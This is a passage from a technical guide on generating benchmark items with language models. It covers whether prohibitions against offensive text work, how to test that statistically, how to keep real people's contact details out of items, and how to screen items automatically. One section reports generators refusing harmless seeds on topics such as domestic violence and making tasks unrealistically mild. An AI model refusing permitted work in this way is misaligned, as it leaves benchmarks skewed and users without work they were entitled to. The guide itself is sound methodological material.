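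Conflict with a model's habits explains the results better than negative wording does, although Tang infers that positive rules are easier to follow than negative ones. The contrary rules included requirements as well as bans, and no rule appeared in both a positive and a negative form. One ordinary rule restricted which outside packages a program could use, and no program broke it.

In a follow-up with Anthropic's Claude Opus and eight new contrary rules, every failure came from a ban on the urllib library. In all nine runs, the model avoided urllib for connecting to a server, as intended, but used another part of it to parse a web address. The model may have applied the ban only to connections. A generator told to avoid hate speech could likewise leave out slurs but keep a joke that depends on a stereotype.

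Tang also compared three ways of writing the same rules, from full sentences to terse tags, and overall compliance was between 96% and 97% for all of them. A generator's own report that it complied isn't much use. When a model reviewed the programs, it disagreed with the automatic scorer 40 times and was more lenient in 29 of those cases.

### Tests on ordinary writing

A benchmark developer would most like to know how often a current model writes something offensive in ordinary text, with and without an instruction not to. No published comparison of this kind seems to exist for overtly offensive text. One partial substitute covers stereotypes in ordinary stories, and another covers overt toxicity in response to provocative prompts.

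Le Jeune and colleagues studied stereotypes in short stories by 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a religion or an income level, and a situation, such as a job interview. Other models then read the stories and recorded the attributes that the writing model had added. If an added attribute appeared unusually often with an assigned one, the team counted the pair as an association, and volunteers in the UK rated how harmful it was. In the main study, 12 of the 23 models unusually often added a Jewish identity to characters who worked in business, finance or law.

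The team compared three instructions in a smaller test of 3,555 prompts. When the instruction didn't mention fairness, the stories contained 94 harmful associations that at least two models shared. There were also 94 when the instruction asked for stories written "with a focus on fairness and objectivity", and 81 when it included the ban on stereotypes.

The fall from 94 to 81 harmful associations could still be chance. Thirty disappeared under the ban, but 17 new ones appeared. The request for fairness removed 17 and added 17, so much of this turnover is probably noise. After correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value for the ban's effect on harmful associations was 0.12. Its effect on all associations, harmful or not, was much clearer, with a fall from 393 to 327. The ban evidently changed the stories, but it's less certain that it made them less harmful. The test didn't cover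 slurs or insults.

Kini and colleagues did measure overt toxicity, but with prompts chosen to provoke it. They had small open models continue about 1,200 pieces of text, many of them abusive, under either a neutral system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) or one that prohibited toxic content. The table gives the share of continuations that Google's Perspective classifier rated as probably toxic.

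| Model | Neutral instruction | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 21.3% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.3% | 21.5% |
| s1.1-1.5B (a reasoning model) | 39.4% | 40.5% |

The same kind of instruction removed six-sevenths of the toxic continuations from one model and none from another. The models in the study are small (the largest has 14 billion parameters) and the prompts are nothing like benchmark seeds, so we can infer little about a current generator from the percentages. But because the effect varied so much between models, a prohibition that worked well with one generator can't be assumed to work with the next.

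### Why a clean sample doesn't credit the instruction

Suppose the research group's generator would write one offensive item per 1,000 on average without a prohibition. The chance that 100 randomly chosen items are all clean is then 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If the prohibition halved the rate, the chance would be 95%, and if it prevented every violation, 100%. A clean sample is therefore likely in all three cases, and only about 1.1 times as likely with a perfect prohibition as with a useless one.

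Larger samples help, but only slowly. At the same rate of one in 1,000, a sample of 200 items, the size that Dong and colleagues used, would be clean 82% of the time without any instruction, and a sample of 500 would be clean 61% of the time. The true rate may well be lower than one in 1,000, because modern models rarely write overtly harmful text, as Le Jeune and colleagues observe. At the 0.027% rate of hate flags in *From Real to Synthetic*, a sample of 100 items would be clean 97% of the time.

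A clean sample puts an upper limit on the prevalence of offensive content, whatever kept the items clean. But it doesn't show, alone, that the prohibition prevented such content. The generator's training may have been enough to prevent it, or the seeds may have been so bland that there was little to prevent.

### Comparing prompts with and without the prohibition

To find out what the prohibition contributes, the group has to generate items with and without it. It runs two prompts that differ only in the prohibition, using the same seeds, generator and settings. The runs should alternate, because a company can update a model from one week to the next. Someone then mixes the two sets of items and removes any sign of which prompt produced them, and readers judge them all against the written standard. Readers have to judge the items before any filtering, because the filter will hide part of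 the difference.

The difficulty is the number of items. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number needed in each set is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits how often chance alone would produce a positive result. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means the test should detect a real difference of the assumed size four times out of five. If the prohibition reduces violations from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives about 4,700 items per set.

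With that many items, the group would expect 47 violations without the prohibition and 23 or 24 with it. The gap between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 8 from chance alone. The expected gap is 2.8 times that standard deviation, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. With 100 items in each set, the expected counts would be 1 and 0.5, which are too close to tell apart.

| Violations without the prohibition | With it | Items needed in each set |
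|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

A very effective prohibition is easier to detect (third row). But at the low rates one hopes for in ordinary benchmark items, detecting even a halving of the rate takes far more reading than most groups can manage. The numbers also hold only if items are independent, but items from one seed tend to resemble each other. With 200 seeds, 4,700 items means 23 or 24 from each. The group would do better to write more seeds, and it should compare the two prompts seed by seed.

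A classifier can reduce the reading by flagging suspicious items for people to judge. If it misses half of the violations in both sets, the comparison stays fair but needs about twice as many items to find the same number of violations. A more serious problem arises if the prohibition changes the kind of violation, for example by removing slurs but leaving implied insults, which the classifier rarely catches. The count would then fall by a larger proportion than the real number of violations. People can check for this by judging a random sample of unflagged items from each set.

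Using provocative seeds also saves effort. If 10% of the items generated from scenes about bullies and angry neighbours are offensive without the prohibition, 430 items per set are enough to detect a halving of that rate. The result may not hold for ordinary seeds, which are less likely to lead the model to write an insult. The prohibition might work better on those, or there might be almost nothing for it to prevent. The test is still a good way to choose between two wordings or two generators.

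Many groups don't need the comparison. People who download the benchmark mainly care how many offensive items it contains, and a group can measure that without knowing why the number is low. It can describe the prohibition as a precaution and make no claim about its effect. A group needs the comparison if it wants to recommend its prompt to others or rely on the prompt to skip later checks.

### Better wording and safer seeds

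The studies offer only modest guidance on wording. Rana suggests either forbidding a category instead of a single word ("any cities" instead of "Paris") or describing what the text should contain, but tested neither. It seems sensible at least to leave lists of slurs out of the generation prompt. They can go in a screen run on the generated text.

Positive wording has no clear advantage. In the StereoTales comparison, the positive request had no measurable effect, and only the ban reduced the number of associations. But the positive request was vague, while the ban named stereotypes outright, so the difference may have more to do with how specific the instructions were. A prohibition can use the specific terms of the group's written standard, and the prompt can also describe what to write. For a set of customer complaints, it might allow customers to be angry about the product or the service,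 and rule out remarks about an employee's race, religion, sex, accent or disability.

Changing the seeds is likely to make more difference than changing the wording. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave models both toxic and harmless text to continue. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced toxic continuations for 63% of the toxic prompts and 2.6% of the harmless ones, and Mistral 7B Instruct did so for 79% and 4.7%. Toxic prompts led to toxic text about 17 to 24 times as often as harmless ones, while the largest reduction from a prohibition in the table for Kini and colleagues' study was sevenfold. The two studies used different prompts and models, and few benchmark seeds are as toxic as those prompts, so a group shouldn't expect a 20-fold improvement. But the results of both studies are a reason to look at the seeds before adjusting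 the prohibition.

Reading the seeds also takes little work, since two people can get through all 200 of the research group's seeds in a day. They should look for insults and stereotypes in the worked examples, which a generator tends to imitate, and for situations whose only natural ending is offensive. They can often fix a seed and keep the task. For example, a dispute between neighbours about a fence tests the same arithmetic as one about their religion.

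A model given clean seeds can still write harmful items. Singh and colleagues give an example in which Mistral-7B, an older open model, continued a neutral-looking prompt with harmful text. They also argue that a safety reminder in the prompt doesn't change what produces such text inside the model.

### What the instruction costs

A prohibition can make a generator refuse harmless work. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a safety-oriented system prompt made all three tested models safer, but its effect on legitimate requests varied by model. Refusals matter for a benchmark because they cluster around certain topics. If a generator refuses seeds about domestic violence, drug doses or the history of slavery, and the software keeps running until it has 10,000 items, the finished set will be the right size but contain too little on those subjects. The group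 can detect this by recording refusals for each seed. It should also search the finished items for phrases such as "I can't help with", because software sometimes stores a refusal as a question.

The generator may also apply the instruction too broadly and make the tasks unrealistically mild. Real customers swear, and real witnesses describe injuries. A model that can summarise a polite complaint may do worse on a furious one, and a benchmark without furious complaints won't measure the difference. A test like OR-Bench needs harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and a general ban on anything dangerous could remove them.

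In StereoTales, the ban on stereotypes removed a net 66 associations, but volunteers had rated only 13 of these as harmful, so the instruction affected much more than its target. Losing the other patterns may be harmless, and may even be welcome in a set of short stories.

Gill and colleagues found lower difficulty in model-written benchmarks, but their prompts were written for other purposes, and nobody seems to have measured how much prohibitions contribute to the effect. A group can measure this for its own benchmark with far fewer items than it needs to measure offence. If a test model answers 70% of items correctly without the prohibition and 80% with it, about 290 items per set are enough to detect the difference. The group should run several models, since an instruction could make items easier for one and not for another. It should also compare topics and refusals between the sets,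 because a set can lose an entire subject while its average difficulty stays the same.

If the prohibition turns out to have serious drawbacks, the group can limit it to the fields that don't need difficult content, or leave it out for a few sensitive seeds and have people read every item generated from those seeds.

### Models that never see the prohibition

The prohibition is in the generation prompt, but the models being tested receive only the finished items, so an instruction that worked perfectly on the generator has no direct effect on their answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, even the instruction-trained models gave toxic continuations to a few percent of the harmless prompts. Those models were small, and current ones probably do this less often, but people also run benchmarks on small, old and experimental models.

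The fact that one model rarely produces toxic text is little evidence that related models will rarely do so. Using neutral instructions and the provocative prompts, Kini and colleagues found toxic text in 7% of continuations from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 33% of those from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model of the same size and family.

A developer could add the prohibition to every test item, but the scores would then measure how models perform under a safety instruction, and such instructions affect some models far more than others. For most benchmarks, it is better to leave the items unchanged and check each model's answers separately before publishing them.

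## Keeping real people's details out

A reader can check a benchmark item for insults from its text alone, but the text doesn't show whether personal details belong to a real person. If a story gives a plumber's full name, home town and mobile number, two readers could agree that the plumber is invented and both be wrong.

The written standard therefore has to work without anyone knowing who is real, which it can do by restricting the kinds of detail an item may contain. Email addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers have to come from sets that belong to nobody. Invented people may have names, but not together with a street address or an exact date of birth. Public figures may appear with well-documented facts, so a history question can name Marie Curie, but an item shouldn't invent an illness for a living politician.

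The standard also has to cover people whom an item identifies without naming them. "The only female fire chief" in a particular village identifies one person, which the name "John Smith" alone does not.

### Memorisation, carry-over and chance matches

A generator may reproduce a real person's details that it memorised in training. It may also copy details from private text that the developers put in the prompt or used to train it further. Or it may invent details that match a real person by chance.

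Each of these needs a different check. Memorised details were usually public at some point, so a web search has a fair chance of finding them. Details that carry over may exist only in the developers' own files, so only the developers can compare them with the items. A chance match has no source to compare the item with.

Invented phone numbers often match real ones by chance. If a quarter of the well-formed numbers in a country are in use, about ten of every 40 that a generator invents will belong to someone.

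Matches on both name and date of birth are rarer, but more common than one might expect. For *ProfileFoundry* (2026), Selvam and Ghosh used conventional software to generate 100,000 fictional adults from eight countries, and found seven pairs with the same name and date of birth. A country with 50 million adults would give each fictional person about 500 times as many possible matches. At the same rate, about 7% of the fictional people would share a name and date of birth with someone real. This estimate is very rough. It would be too high if the software reuses names more often than real parents do, which it may, and too low because most of the other profiles came from different countries.

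### Four studies of leaked details

Most research on whether models memorise private text or carry it into synthetic text comes from people studying privacy attacks, so the figures don't apply directly to benchmarks. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, and Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested whether models reproduce contact details from their training data. Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, and Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, studied what remains of private text after a model turns it into synthetic text.

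| Study | What the models did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Listed email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, with no person named in the prompt | For the largest model, fewer than 0.3% were real (140 addresses and 2,074 phone numbers) |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | GPT-Neo-1.3B continued 5,000 prompts, such as "please send an email to" | An average of 1,632 distinct email-like strings per run, of which 27 matched addresses in the Enron part of its training data |
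| Ma and Rajtmajer | Rewrote Reddit posts about financial hardship, with masking before and after | A detector flagged identifying-looking content in 0.5% to 1.2% of samples |
| Meeus and colleagues | Mistral-7B trained on film reviews or news, then wrote similar text | From the new text alone, an attack could partly tell which records had been in the training data (scores of 0.71 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5) |

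The percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. A string that looks like an email address may not belong to anyone, and an attack can detect that a record was in the training data without recovering any of its text.

### When models reproduce contact details

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier research overstated memorisation because its prompts gave away much of the answer. They measure this with an overlap score:

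overlap = length of the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the detail / length of the detail

The score ignores capitals and punctuation. For an email address, the team scores the parts before and after the @ sign separately, leaves out endings such as ".com", and averages the two scores, weighted by length. Suppose a prompt asks for the email of Maria Lopez, and her address is her first name and surname at Gmail. The prompt contains all ten letters of her name and, in the word "email", four of the five letters of "gmail". The overlap is (10 + 4) / 15, or 0.93, and a model could guess the address without having seen it.

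Guessing of this kind explains most of the successes. Luo and colleagues gave their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, the text that came just before each email address in its training data. It reproduced 527 addresses, or 1.08%. The average overlap was 0.90 for these and 0.50 for the addresses it failed to reproduce. Many of the successes with phone numbers came from prompts that already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed by one or two. When the team kept only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

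The team also tried addresses that were not in the training data. At any given level of overlap, the model got these right about as often as the ones it had trained on. This supports the argument about memorisation, but it also points to a risk for benchmark developers. A generator can produce a real person's address without having memorised anything, by combining a common name with a popular email provider.

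Without a name in the prompt, real details were rare. The paper calls this leakage negligible, which is reasonable as a statement about each string. However, 2,074 real phone numbers in 640,000 responses is about one for every 300 responses, which would be too many in a benchmark. (The prompts asked for phone numbers outright, and some of the matches may be chance.)

Makhlouf and colleagues found a prompt that names nobody but still produces many real email addresses. All seven of their models had trained on emails that became public after the energy company Enron collapsed. Given an email header with "From:", "To:" and "Subject:" left blank, GPT-Neo-1.3B produced 172 real Enron addresses per run, compared with 27 for the prompts in the table. GPT-J-6B, the largest model, produced 374, or 7.5% of all the distinct addresses it wrote. A blank header looks like the start of the emails in the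 training data, so a request for a realistic office email thread might have a similar effect, though nobody in these studies tested that.

These counts are minimums, because the team checked only against Enron's addresses and phone numbers. A real address from elsewhere in the training data counted as invented.

The models were much more likely to reproduce addresses that were repeated many times in the training data. Across all the runs, they reproduced three of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once. They reproduced 1,191, or 27%, of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times. An address can appear that often if it is in an email signature that every reply quotes. If the same holds for current generators, the details they have memorised will tend to be those that appear many times online, which a search is most likely to find.

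Among four models that differed only in size, the larger ones also reproduced more real addresses, rising from 1 per run with the blank header at 70 million parameters to 263 at 1.4 billion. Current generators are far larger, but their developers may also have removed more duplicates from the training data and trained the models not to give out contact details. The rates in these older models are therefore a poor guide to the rates in current ones.

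### Traces of private text

Meeus and colleagues planted test records, each repeated 12 times, among film reviews or news articles and trained a model on the mixture. The model then wrote a synthetic dataset of the same size. Their attack used only this synthetic text to estimate which of 1,000 candidate records had been in the training data. A score of 0.71 means that the attack ranks a record that was included above one that wasn't 71% of the time.

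The synthetic text contained almost no copied passages. A related test used 50-word records repeated 16 times. Of the 43 eight-word sequences in each record, an average of only 0.1 appeared in the synthetic text, whether or not the record had been used in training. The records used in training instead left small changes in which words tended to appear together, which a search for copied sentences would have missed.

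This was deliberately close to a worst case. Few real documents are repeated 12 times, and the attack could use four comparison models trained on nearly the same data, which a real attacker would rarely have. Learning that a record was in the training data is also less harmful than learning its contents, unless membership is itself sensitive, as it would be for an addiction clinic's patients.

Ma and Rajtmajer started from private posts and tried to remove traces of them from the generated text. Their method masks anything that looks like an identifier, summarises each post in more abstract terms and has a language model write variations. It then discards the variations that most resemble the originals or seem most likely to be memorised, and masks the rest again. In one comparison using Microsoft's Phi-4, an attack that looked for unusually predictable text scored 0.54 against this method,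 close to guessing. The attack scored 0.78 against a simpler method that rewrites each post individually, so rewriting a private document is evidently not enough to hide that it was used.

Even after masking both the seeds and the output, a detector flagged between 5 and 12 of every 1,000 synthetic posts. In a benchmark of 10,000 items, that would be 50 to 120. Ma and Rajtmajer rightly avoid treating every flag as a leak, because the detector responds to text that looks identifying, whether or not it belongs to anyone. The rate is a measure of how many items still need attention. (The method can also add random noise when it chooses between summaries, which limits how much any one post can influence the choice. The noise was switched off for this test.)

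### Chatbots that gave out private numbers

Several people have learned from strangers who contacted them that a chatbot was giving out their phone number. In June 2025, the Guardian reported that Meta's WhatsApp assistant had given a man looking for a train company's helpline the number of someone unconnected to the company. Meta replied that the number was publicly available and shared its first five digits with the helpline, so it is unclear whether the assistant copied the number from existing text or got the helpline's number wrong and produced a real one by chance.

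In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported on similar cases in MIT Technology Review. Her article covered research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva on how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's notice *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026). In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a reporter describes getting their own address and phone number from ChatGPT, both out of date. An old phone number can still cause trouble because the phone company may have reassigned it.

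Pérez Colomé's *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…* (2026) describes a more recent case from Spain, in which a man received calls meant for cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies after Gemini and ChatGPT gave out his number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) identifies him as Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer, and reports at least eight calls and messages between August and October. One woman who wanted a refund for a late order sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash listed his number as the pharmacy's.

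Experts disagree about where the number came from. Fernando has had it since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks it may have entered the models' data from business websites. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, suggests the models may have made it up, since the digits they generate aren't completely random and the same combination can recur. Google also suggested that the models could have made it up.

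A benchmark team can't be expected to settle this for hundreds of phone numbers if experts can't settle it for one. Replacing every number that could be real is more practical. An empty search result also proves little. Radar Digital reports that a Google search for Fernando's number found nothing, although the number was in daily use.

### Using placeholders that belong to nobody

The best protection for contact details is to stop the generator from choosing them. The generator is prompted to write a label, such as CUSTOMER_EMAIL, wherever an item needs an address or a number. A script then replaces each label with a safe value. The script must use the same value in the item and the reference answer, or a model that copies the address correctly will be marked wrong.

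For email, the internet standard RFC 2606 permanently reserves all domains ending in ".example", along with example.com, example.net and example.org. Selvam and Ghosh used a ".example" domain for all the personal and work addresses of their fictional people. For phone numbers, North America sets aside 555-0100 to 555-0199 in each area code for fiction. The British regulator Ofcom reserves several ranges for television and radio drama, including the mobile numbers from 07700 900000 to 07700 900999. Where a country has no such range, benchmark writers can often leave the number out.

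Nobody reserves personal names in this way. A script can combine common first names with common surnames, so that the name alone doesn't identify anyone. A rare name may look more obviously invented but is riskier, because if it belongs to a real person, it may belong to only one. Common names are safe only when used with reserved domains, because a model can easily guess a real address from a name.

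Placeholders have drawbacks. Software inside a task may reject ".example" as invalid, and a checker that looks for realism, like MAGPIE's, may mark the item down unless its instructions explain the placeholders. A model under test might also recognise the address as fake and treat the scenario as an exercise, which matters in a benchmark about handling private information. Developers could instead register an ordinary-looking domain and use addresses there, but they would have to keep renewing it, since anyone could buy it after it lapsed and receive mail sent to those addresses.

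The generator can also write a phone number directly into a line of dialogue instead of using a placeholder, so a search is still needed.

### Searching for patterns

A pattern search finds text with a certain shape, such as an @ sign between a name and a domain. It should cover every field of every item, including reference answers and worked examples. If the developers have used placeholders from an approved list, they have to remove any other text shaped like an email address or phone number, but they don't need to work out whether it is real.

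The same search can cover web links, social media handles, identity numbers and street addresses, though it will miss many addresses because their formats vary so much. The script should also count how often each value appears. If one unapproved phone number appears in items from 15 unrelated seeds, the generator may tend to produce it, as Gemini perhaps did with Fernando's number.

A search pattern misses details written in a format it doesn't allow. The email pattern that Luo and colleagues published allows only unaccented letters, digits and a few symbols before the @ sign, so it would miss an address that begins "josé@". When they collected phone numbers from the training data, they required a plus sign and a country code, which greatly reduced false matches. This suited them because they needed clean examples and didn't need to find every number. For a benchmark developer, missing a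 number matters more than a false match. Characters in a story usually give their number in the local format, without a country code, so the search has to accept local formats, even though it will then also match some order numbers and dates.

Ordinary patterns don't catch an email address written as "maria at company dot com", a number spelled out in words, or digits that a customer reads out over two turns of a conversation. They also miss names and descriptions altogether.

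### Recognising names and looking up combinations

A checker can find names with a recogniser, a model trained to mark the people, places and organisations in a text. Some languages have no reliable recogniser, so Luo and colleagues used a standard one for ten widely used languages and a general language model for the others. If a script filled in the names, comparing its list with the recogniser's can show which names the generator added.

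A name recogniser can miss nicknames, unusual spellings and names that are also ordinary words, like Hope or Baker. It also can't detect a person whom an item describes but doesn't name, such as a fire chief. It lists the names it finds without showing which ones belong to real people.

The next step is to look up combinations of details, because a name with a town or a profession identifies a person much better than a name alone. Selvam and Ghosh compared their fictional people with 683,897 fairly well-known people in Wikidata, a public database, using name plus birth year and name plus birth city, and got 342 flags. Their method allowed about one false match per 10,000 look-ups, so if they looked up each of the 100,000 profiles both ways, about 20 flags would be errors. Most of the rest would be real overlaps with someone well known, but a profile that shares a name and birth year with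 a real person doesn't necessarily describe that person.

This comparison can't find matches with people who aren't well known, and they are most of the people a benchmark might expose. Selvam and Ghosh leave them out because there is no complete register that researchers could responsibly use, and building one would itself endanger privacy. A web search covers more people than Wikidata, but it can also miss a real person's details, as Fernando's case shows. Whoever does the search should enter only the name and one other detail. Typing an invented diagnosis next to a real person's name sends both to the search company.

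Asking a language model whether a character is real doesn't solve the problem either. Selvam and Ghosh gave three models 160 pairs of records with too little evidence to tell whether both described the same person. The models should have passed these cases on. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 92.5% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 98% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in only 61%. In nearly all the errors, the model declared a match without enough evidence. In a benchmark, such an error would only mean replacing a name unnecessarily. But these models had two records to compare, while a benchmark checker has only the item and whatever it remembers or can look up.

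Developers don't have to prove that a character is real before changing the name. If a look-up finds a plausible match, or if the item gives enough detail to single someone out, changing the town, job or age is usually quicker than investigating further. The developers then need to check that the answer is still correct.

### Items based on real documents

Items that start from real emails, medical notes, chat logs or forum posts need separate treatment because the developers know that a real person is involved. Replacing the name and phone number isn't enough. If a bus driver's post mentions twins, a rare disease and a pending eviction, a neighbour could still recognise the driver, and a pattern search for identifiers wouldn't flag any of those details.

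The developers should first decide whether they need the real document. Often they need only its structure, such as a complaint followed by a partial refund, and can describe that to the generator without showing it the text. If they do need the document, they should remove identifying details before the generator sees it, and record which document each item came from.

A person can read each item next to its source and ask whether the author, or someone who knows the author, would recognise it. A script can help by marking long runs of words that appear in both. This catches copying but not faithful paraphrase, and Meeus and colleagues showed that statistical traces can remain even when almost nothing is copied. If the fact that someone's record was used is itself sensitive, reading the items can't establish that they are safe to publish. The developers would need a method with a formal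 privacy guarantee, or different source material.

Several items can also identify a person together even if no single item does. One might mention the bus driver's twins, another the disease and a third the eviction, all with the same invented name. Ma and Rajtmajer acknowledge that their tests don't cover this risk, since they examined each sample individually. Someone should therefore read all the items from one document together, and the script that fills in names should give the character a different name in each item.

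## Screening every item automatically

Reading the research group's 10,000 items at 30 seconds each would take one person about 83 hours. An automatic screen can test them all in an afternoon. Pattern searches work for email addresses and phone numbers because these have a recognisable format. Offensive text has no such format, so developers look for it using word lists, classifiers trained on labelled examples, or a language model asked to judge the text.

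Each of these methods will pass some items that violate the standard and flag some that don't. A developer needs to know both error rates, because it is easy to lower one by raising the other.

### Word lists

A word-list script splits each item into words, usually reduces them to their dictionary forms, and flags the item if any word is on the list. The script has no score threshold to adjust, so adding words to the list is the only way to make the screen stricter.

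Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested four trained models and HurtLex, a list that covers more than 50 languages. They used public test statements that native speakers had written or validated in 11 languages. The hateful statements contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless ones resembled hate speech on the surface, for instance by quoting an insult to condemn it.

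In English, the list flagged 53% of the harmless statements and only 39% of the hateful ones. It caught the hateful ones largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of the false alarms. The team had removed very common words from the list. With those words left in, it flagged 70% of the harmless statements and 54% of the hateful ones.

The list flagged nothing in Hindi because it was in Devanagari script and the test statements were in Latin letters. Counting only false alarms would therefore make it appear to work best in Hindi.

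These results favour a short list of words that are nearly always abusive, with their common misspellings, in every script the benchmark uses. Such a list will reliably catch known slurs but miss nearly all implicit insults, and a reader can see at once why it flagged an item.

### Classifiers, guard models and checkers

A classifier gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for toxicity or for several categories of harm. Software flags the text if the score reaches a chosen threshold. A guard model is a language model further trained to check prompts and responses against a list of harms. It usually outputs a label such as "safe" or "unsafe".

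A general chat model can also act as the checker. Its advantage is that the prompt can include the group's own written standard, with examples. If the software can access the probabilities of the possible verdicts, it can use them as a score.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared general models and guards on about 1,400 English items from seven existing safety datasets. Roughly half were harmful. Each general model had to choose between an option that flagged the item and one that didn't.

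| General model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |

The four guards had fewer false alarms than the general models, which averaged 33%, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of the test fell outside it. Before relying on a guard, a group should therefore compare the guard's categories with its own standard.

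Most of these models date from 2024, and a current frontier model with a detailed standard may well do better. The question's format can also change the result. When Hu swapped the letters of the two options, the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in four of 12 combinations of model and dataset. A group can test for this by running some items both ways.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is a common default, but it has no fixed meaning. The toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested typically gave harmless statements a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 42% of them in French and 58% in Portuguese.

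Choosing which labels count as a flag also sets a threshold. The guard model Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe". In 10 of the 11 languages, its smallest version labeled 40% to 50% of the harmless statements "unsafe". Counting "controversial" as a flag too raised the flagged share to between 78% and 85%.

To choose a threshold, the group needs labeled items, such as planted violations and several hundred ordinary items that people have judged acceptable. It scores these items and calculates sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds. It should set some of the items aside to measure the final error rates, since the chosen threshold will suit the items used to choose it.

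The right threshold depends on what happens to flagged items. Suppose that lowering it raises sensitivity from 50% to 90% and reduces specificity from 99% to 95%. If ten of the 10,000 items violate the standard, the screen will catch four more of them and wrongly flag about 400 more acceptable items. Reading those 400 takes a little over three hours, which most groups can manage. If software simply deletes whatever the screen flags, the same change removes another 4% of the benchmark.

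Hu expresses this trade-off as a formula:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of harmful items, and one miss counts as much as λ false alarms. When π was 5% or less and λ was 1, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest weighted error of the six open general models, although it misses more than half of the harmful items. The two gpt models in the table would have a lower weighted error than OLMo at any π, because both have lower false-alarm and miss rates.

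If misses and false alarms counted equally, having no screen would be better still at a prevalence of 0.1%. With OLMo's error rates, screening is worthwhile only if a miss counts more than 200 times as much as a false alarm. That weight isn't extreme when a false alarm takes half a minute to check and a miss means publishing an insult. Ordinary benchmark items should also cause far fewer false alarms than Hu's items, many of which came from datasets designed to be difficult.

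### Implicit offence and other languages

The table gives results for the five screens in the study by Sabadin and colleagues, in three of the 11 languages. In each cell, the first number is the share of harmless look-alikes flagged and the second is the share of implicit hate missed.

| Screen | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list (HurtLex) | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
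| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

PolyGuard missed almost no implicit hate in English, but it also flagged most of the harmless statements. To measure a screen's ability independently of its threshold, the team calculated how often the screen scored a hateful statement higher than a harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the toxicity classifier was close to that in every language, at 0.52 to 0.64.

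The smallest guard averaged 0.65 over nine of the languages, and both larger ones averaged 0.81. In Arabic and Hindi, which were both among PolyGuard's training languages, none of the three scored above 0.59. A larger model can therefore screen much better in English but hardly any better in another language, even one that its developers say it covers.

The false-alarm rates don't apply to an ordinary benchmark, because the harmless statements were deliberately hard cases. The guards were also tested on a task they weren't built for, since their developers trained them to judge requests to chatbots. All three authors have ties to a company that makes systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in showing that existing tools rely too much on wording. But they didn't test the company's products, and they released the result for every test statement.

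*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the AutoMod filter on the streaming site Twitch, found that the filter caught 22% of hateful messages overall, but only 6% and 7% in two datasets of implicit hate.

### Finance, medicine and law

A general screen can miss harmful content written in technical language. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested moderation tools on harmful and harmless text about finance, medicine and law. One harmful prompt was a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so this was a request for help misleading people about that risk.

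The study reports F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. On prompts, Google's Perspective scored 0.3, OpenAI's moderation tool 0.5, Microsoft's Azure filter 14.1 and the guard model WildGuard 84.4. The team's own guard scored 93.3, helped by training data from the same pipeline as the test.

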